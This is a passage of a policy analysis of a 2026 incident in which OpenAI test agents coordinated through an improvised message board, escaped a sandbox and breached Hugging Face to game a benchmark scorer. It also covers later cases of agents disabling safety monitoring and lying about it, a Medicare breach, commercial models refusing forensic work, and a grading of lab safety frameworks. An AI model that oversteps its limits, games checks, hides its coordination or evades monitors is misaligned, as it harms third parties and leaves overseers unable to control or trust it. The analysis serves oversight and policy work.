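OpenAI's incident response plan appears to have left important decisions open. The company is now adding rules on which kinds of misaligned behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

OpenAI also did not run AI monitors on these tests, though it used them to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. It had left out the safeguards that protect its commercial products because the tests were meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. After the incident, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT set-up can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

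OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but by the time it made this assessment, the company had studied the incident closely and improved its monitoring of the behaviour involved. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the test continued after the June 27 alert, which gave OpenAI two weeks' warning.

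### Why the warnings went nowhere

OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice on June 27. The alert may have looked normal because it reported network probing, which a test of hacking ability might be expected to produce. Staff who see many such alerts may stop asking whether the agents are attacking the target they were given. Scenarios by Carlucci and colleagues and by Mylius had anticipated failures like this.

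The information also stayed with the people who found it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other. They saw the incident as a compromised service. Staff removed the shared login, blocked the known routes, rebuilt the service and told its supplier about the flaw. These repairs unintentionally erased the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

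This response was quick and reasonable as ordinary security work, but the agents were back online within about a day of the tests resuming and had built a new message board by that evening. The prototype had trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Rebuilding the service removed the notes and one way out, but it did not reduce the model's tendency to look for other ways out.

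The July 5 response needed both security specialists, to ask which flaw let an intruder through, and alignment researchers, to ask why so many agents were looking for flaws and what they had learned from succeeding. OpenAI now accepts that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, and that it needs specialists from several teams to recognise such cases.

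A written trigger for stopping the test would have helped on June 27. For example, staff could be required to stop a test if any agent communicates outside its permitted channels, and to wait until someone from the alignment team has looked at it. Stopping a test does little harm, so many false alarms would be acceptable. The rule might not have prevented the break-in, because stopping the test would not have changed the model's habits. But people who understood what the message board meant would have seen it 11 days before the agents built the next one.

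### Detection and analysis at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI. The company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that connecting several alerts exposed the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of defence had already raised alerts while the attack was under way, but the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have, and nobody connected them in time.

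The security team cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13. By then the agents had taken about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, 44% of them on the Saturday. At Hugging Face, much as at OpenAI, the tools detected something but the organisation did not treat it as urgent. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

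The investigators needed AI to reconstruct thousands of actions, which meant giving it real attack commands to analyse. Hugging Face reports that it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

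The account of these refusals comes from Hugging Face itself, but the company has given it twice and named the models, so there is little reason to doubt it. The refusals hindered the analysis of the attack but seem to have had nothing to do with how late Hugging Face detected it. Using GLM-5.2, the company finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. It also kept stolen passwords and attack data on its own systems. Hugging Face does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A company without the staff or hardware to run a large model might have lost much more time.

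The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, advises responders to test such a model before they need it, and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions is no substitute. AI developers have another reason to test one in advance, because the model they would normally use may be the one under investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A response plan should therefore name an alternative model, preferably from another developer.

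### Containment, misalignment or pressure

People have explained the incident as a containment error, as misalignment, and as a result of pressure to ship products. The evidence for a containment error is the most straightforward. The sandbox depended on an internet-connected service that agents could reach, and many tests shared one login for it. OpenAI had checked the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. This attack would have failed without the indirect connection to the internet.

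That explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Most of them were working on a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program by using a particular flaw. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

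Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as news reports first said. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but they wanted to convince the scorer that they had solved the tasks properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so days of hacking brought them no benefit.

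Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning found that many had recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, and had joined in anyway. Their instructions had clearly limited them to the intended flaw. One agent hesitated over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, including one that wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical. We won't." The reasoning supports a less innocent account than the comments made in July, when Forlini suggested that the agents might not have thought of their work as cheating and a Hugging Face engineer noted that they had only simulated their destructive commands.

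This is strong evidence of misalignment, in the ordinary sense that the models knowingly acted against their developer's intentions. The misalignment came partly from training. OpenAI found that the prototype increasingly probed its surroundings during one training run, and sometimes received a reward after succeeding that way. The company calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents, all at once. But it admits that, in training on this scale, it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Impossible tasks will therefore keep occurring, and OpenAI deliberately trains its models to be persistent and work together.

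The evidence for commercial pressure is weaker. Employees told the magazine Wired about pressure to ship, and some of the timing fits. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol that month. But the model mainly responsible was a research prototype with no launch date. Employees' accounts of the working atmosphere do not establish why an engineer let a test continue on June 27. The independent investigators could not settle that question because OpenAI's own decisions were outside the agreed scope of their work. The best evidence would be the messages staff exchanged on June 27 and July 5–7, which OpenAI has not published.

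These explanations are compatible. Misalignment best explains why the agents attacked, and weak containment best explains why they succeeded. Poor escalation, whether or not commercial pressure caused it, let the problem continue for weeks. A company that only repaired its sandbox would repeat the July 5 response on a larger scale.

### One success shared by hundreds

The message board also undermined the assumption in many safety tests that each run is independent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Only about 1,200 used the board, but about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

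Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The average agent looks very safe, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

If the agents are isolated, about two get out on average, but if they share a message board, the first to succeed can tell all the others how. Planners therefore have to estimate both how likely it is that any agent will succeed and how many agents could use what it finds. Tests of single agents won't show how many could use it.

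### The other cases and the Medicare portal

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, when the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were also learning to use their message board. The problem therefore extended beyond one test, and it also affected other companies. In May, before the break-in, METR had published a report on internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks.

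Neither total is a rate, because nobody has published the number of jobs the agents did without incident. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also find more cases, so OpenAI's 19 may partly reflect the searching it did after July. A company with no published cases is not necessarily safer.

Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even if the cause was harmless, the cases matter beyond their immediate effects because OpenAI had made monitoring central to its response to the July break-in.

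The most serious delay in telling a victim involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

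If a developer takes about three months to tell a victim about a breach, it may not have noticed the breach, or it may have noticed and been slow to report it. Monitoring would fix the first problem, while the second needs a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it. OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in and told the company the day it found out, so almost all the delay was in detection. Developers should publish three dates for every incident: when it happened, when staff discovered it, and when they told those affected. Lawmakers should also separate detection from reporting, because if a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring can comply and still leave a victim unaware for months.

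### What a near miss can show

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and it settles some questions about catastrophic loss of control. It showed that agents can get through several barriers without a person directing them, cooperate against their developer's wishes, and continue for days before the developer notices. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The table of missed warnings supports this, although in June the detector worked but people did not act on its warning.

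The response was also slow once OpenAI knew something was wrong. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but at 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. These agents ran on another internal model, which had found access material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version. A developer needs to know where every copy of a model is running and what access material its agents have left behind that other models could use.

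The incidents left the harder part of a plan untested, which is dealing with a system that is actively trying to stay out of human control. These agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automatic scorer but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents were also easy to notice. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, overloaded the service they depended on, and eventually set off the July 19 alert through their activity inside OpenAI. A system trying to stay hidden would probably have avoided much of this, so the eight days between the first theft of data and the decisive alert are a poor guide to how long it would take to find a careful adversary.

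The limited damage also does not show that catastrophe is unlikely. If each of OpenAI's 19 published cases had the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, the fact that none did would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 15% per case (1 − 0.05^(1/19)). That limit applies to future models only if they resemble past ones. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances. A developer could study this by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation and making the shortcut progressively more harmful.

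## Checking a plan from outside

Regulators, investors and journalists can read a developer's published plan, but they rarely see whether staff follow it. Most systematic comparisons therefore grade the documents. Evidence of what developers do in practice comes mainly from company surveys, outside reviewers and former employees, and is much less complete.

### Scoring the documents

METR checked which parts each company's policy contained. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded how specific and firm the contents were. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

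On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it never mentions the matter, 50% if it covers it reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A statement that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on defining risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, but its score was only 22%. A full definition needs both a size of harm and a probability, and no company gave both. OpenAI, for example, says what it counts as severe harm but not how likely that harm would have to be before it stopped.

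Whether safeguards are good enough depends on how much risk the company accepts. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. That would meet a limit of one in 2,000 but exceed a limit of one in 10,000. If the company has named no limit, it can call either result acceptable.

Among the safeguards, measures against loss of control scored worst, with a median of 6%. OpenAI had the highest score, 30%, and nine companies got 10% or less. For these measures, most frameworks described research the company hoped to do. Amazon scored 74% for its protections against theft and escape, which it described over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. Companies can evidently write detailed plans where the engineering is mature.

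The immaturity of the science therefore explains some of the low scores, but not those on governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance.

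These scores are already dated because they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy and a version of Google DeepMind's framework that the company has since replaced. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Grading the companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covers more than the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence came from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered.

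The table puts the July 2026 grades beside the SaferAI scores.

| Company | Framework score | Index grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
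| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The weakest area was "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six failed.

Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also highlighted the finding that four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. Google DeepMind's first framework said the company "would" put development or deployment on hold, the second said its response "may involve" doing so, and the two most recent versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its Critical level with one to develop with mitigations.

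The survey also asked about emergencies. Companies could tick any of five capabilities:

- They can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and have tested this in the past year.
- They can quickly restrict what a model does worldwide, and have tested this too.
- They have held at least one full live drill in the past year.
- They have a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
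- They have government contacts and a 24-hour communication procedure for particular risks.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five. It had also reported a drill and a named commander in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition. OpenAI chose "other" and described formal plans with response leads and on-call staff, but did not mention a live drill. Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents. The published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

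Z.ai gave the best answers on emergencies even though it failed three of the six areas and had no published framework. Its answers may well be true, but nobody outside the company has checked them. OpenAI offered better evidence on one point, because it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that the model flattered users too much. Withdrawing a product is different from stopping an agent inside the company, though, and OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one in September 2026.

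### What the scores leave out

A company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing evaluation results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Their method also gives a company credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high.

Readers also need to know both how much a plan requires and how much of it the company has done. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, while OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These answers alone don't show which company has done more, because a framework with few requirements is easier to implement fully. For example, a company that carries out all 20 of the useful measures it promised has fewer in place than one that carries out 30 of 60.

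Rankings also depend on what the scorers count, so small differences probably mean little. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, mainly because Meta's wording was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which also counted things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The two assessments are also not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade companies' frameworks, so agreement between the two on frameworks is weaker confirmation than it looks. Two of the institute's 37 indicators are also odd measures of safety. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey, and on the other for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still have a good plan for controlling its models.

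Neither assessment tests whether companies with higher scores have fewer accidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders on both lists, have since disclosed several break-ins by their models. These break-ins are a reason not to treat a relatively good grade as a forecast. They don't show that the two companies' plans are worse than Mistral's, since both companies run more capable models and may disclose more. The scores are most useful for finding gaps, such as a plan that doesn't name anyone who can stop a model.

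### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their wording without clearly explaining why.

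Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The AI Act, the law behind the code, covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a research model that never leaves the laboratory.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September. To carry it out, they have until December 31, 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

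| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding law | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Give the AI Office a framework that meets its criteria | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor |
| Internal use | Covered | Uncertain for models never meant for release | Minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027 |
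| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | None |

If the company in the earlier example promised its $100 million a year of monitoring in its framework and then skipped it, one Californian fine would cost it 1% of what it saved. If it had $20 billion in revenue, it could face a European fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act. Skipping the monitoring, if the Act required it, would then cost more on average than it saved once the chance of the full fine exceeded about 17% ($100 million ÷ $600 million).

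California's fine could add up if every unmonitored training run were a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to make vague promises, because a promise to respond to serious alerts "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to answer every one within 30 minutes. To prevent this, regulators would have to specify what a plan must contain at minimum, as the EU's code tries to do.

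Under the accord, companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, each auditor will have to use the company's own rules or agree on a standard with it. The federal government is also still gathering basic information. In October, its Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks that covers control of models, and assigned one official to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

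### Who chooses the reviewer, and what the reviewer sees

Anthropic's policy calls for outside review of its Risk Reports once a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic appoints the reviewers. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said they should know AI safety well and have no major conflicts of interest. It also said they would see the report with few or no redactions and assess it publicly.

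Access to the full report is better than access to only the public version, but the trigger for the review is a weak point. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and so whether the review is compulsory. It had already found that judgment difficult by the time it wrote the rule. A fixed schedule, such as one review a year regardless of what the models can do, would leave less to Anthropic's discretion.

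Reviewers can also work without waiting for the trigger. Three reviewers examined Anthropic's August report but had only its text. Reviewers can find a bad inference or a missing threat that way, but they can't tell whether a test went wrong or staff left out an inconvenient result. METR and Redwood Research saw far more after the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not examine OpenAI's own decisions. A review should therefore state what the reviewers asked for and did not get.

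Anthropic's previous policy provided for a different check, a roughly yearly review of whether the company had followed its own procedures. Such a review doesn't show whether the procedures work, but it can establish facts that no one could learn from reading a framework. Suppose a company had 2,000 serious alerts last year and had promised to resolve or act on each within 30 minutes. An auditor who checks 100 at random and finds none late can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 2,000, or 60 alerts, were late. The same result would mean very little if the company chose which 100 to check.

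Companies in most industries pay their auditors, so paying outside testers is a lesser worry, though the Future of Life Institute criticizes OpenAI and Google DeepMind for offering it. It matters more whether the company can drop a critical reviewer or hold back the findings. All twelve frameworks scored zero for promising that outside evaluators could report without interference.

### Whether the company can carry out its plan

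Outsiders also know little about how many people each company has to carry out its plan. The institute asked companies in its survey for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. Z.ai answered "10+" for its one team. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several teams but gave no numbers.

OpenAI's list included Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks; no one seems to have lost a job.

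OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that her publication should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

The two sides agree on much of the arrangement but disagree about what to call it. For a planner, the important question is who combines the evidence. Nobody at OpenAI did so in time before the Hugging Face break-in. Dividing the work by subject could make such a failure more likely, though a head of safety with enough time and staff could prevent it. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by saying who combines the evidence on a new model and how many people worked on this before and after July.

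David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI's two training pauses and the model it shelved support that reply. But Robinson was unusually well placed to see any gap between what staff knew and what the company published. One person's verdict on a culture is hard to verify, but readers can check whether OpenAI's next safety reports cover the same tests and disclose failures as readily as the earlier ones.

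Outsiders depend on such people being free to speak. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made the broadest criticism, which concerns models before their release. He told reporters in September that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not name one.

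OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed part of this. Both had left safeguards off in the tests during which their models broke into other companies' systems. Those were cybersecurity tests, so they don't show that safeguards are usually missing from ordinary internal work. OpenAI told the institute that it monitored all its standard internal coding agents and could see their full conversations and reasoning.

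Chan's point about testing has firmer support. When asked about its outside safety tests, OpenAI said they had finished only after it had deployed the model widely among its staff. If the main danger comes from a model working inside the company, those tests came too late to protect against it.

### Ten questions to ask

An outsider with little time should start with the questions about stopping a model and about internal use, because both issues were central to the 2026 incidents. The question about competitors is easy to overlook. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, in their frameworks, consider their own models' risk relative to competitors' models. Such a plan can become weaker as competitors' models change, even if no one edits it.

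For each question, a dated record is better evidence than a policy, and a record that an outsider selected is better still. If a company says it can't publish the evidence for security reasons, it can show the evidence to an auditor and let the auditor report the answer.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How much risk will the company accept? | A size of harm and a maximum probability, with the method used to estimate both |
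| Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed a threshold? | Named tests and the results that would count, published before the company tests the model |
| Do the rules apply before release? | The dates when training began, when each safety test ended and when staff first used the model widely |
| Do the safeguards against loss of control work now? | Results of attempts to defeat them, the share of internal work they cover, and a list of those still in research |
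| Who can stop a model at three in the morning? | A named post and a deputy, with a record of past stops and how long they took |
| Can leaders overrule the safety staff? | The written rule, the number of times they have done so, and whether the board knew |
| Has the company practised for an emergency? | The date of the last live drill, the time taken to stop everything, and the faults still unrepaired |
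| What could make the plan weaker? | Every clause that depends on competitors, and a log of past changes with reasons |
| Could an outside reviewer deliver bad news? | Who chose the reviewer, what the company withheld, and a contract that allows publication without its approval |
| Are there enough people to carry out the plan? | Staff numbers and departures for each safety team, and the name of whoever combines their findings |
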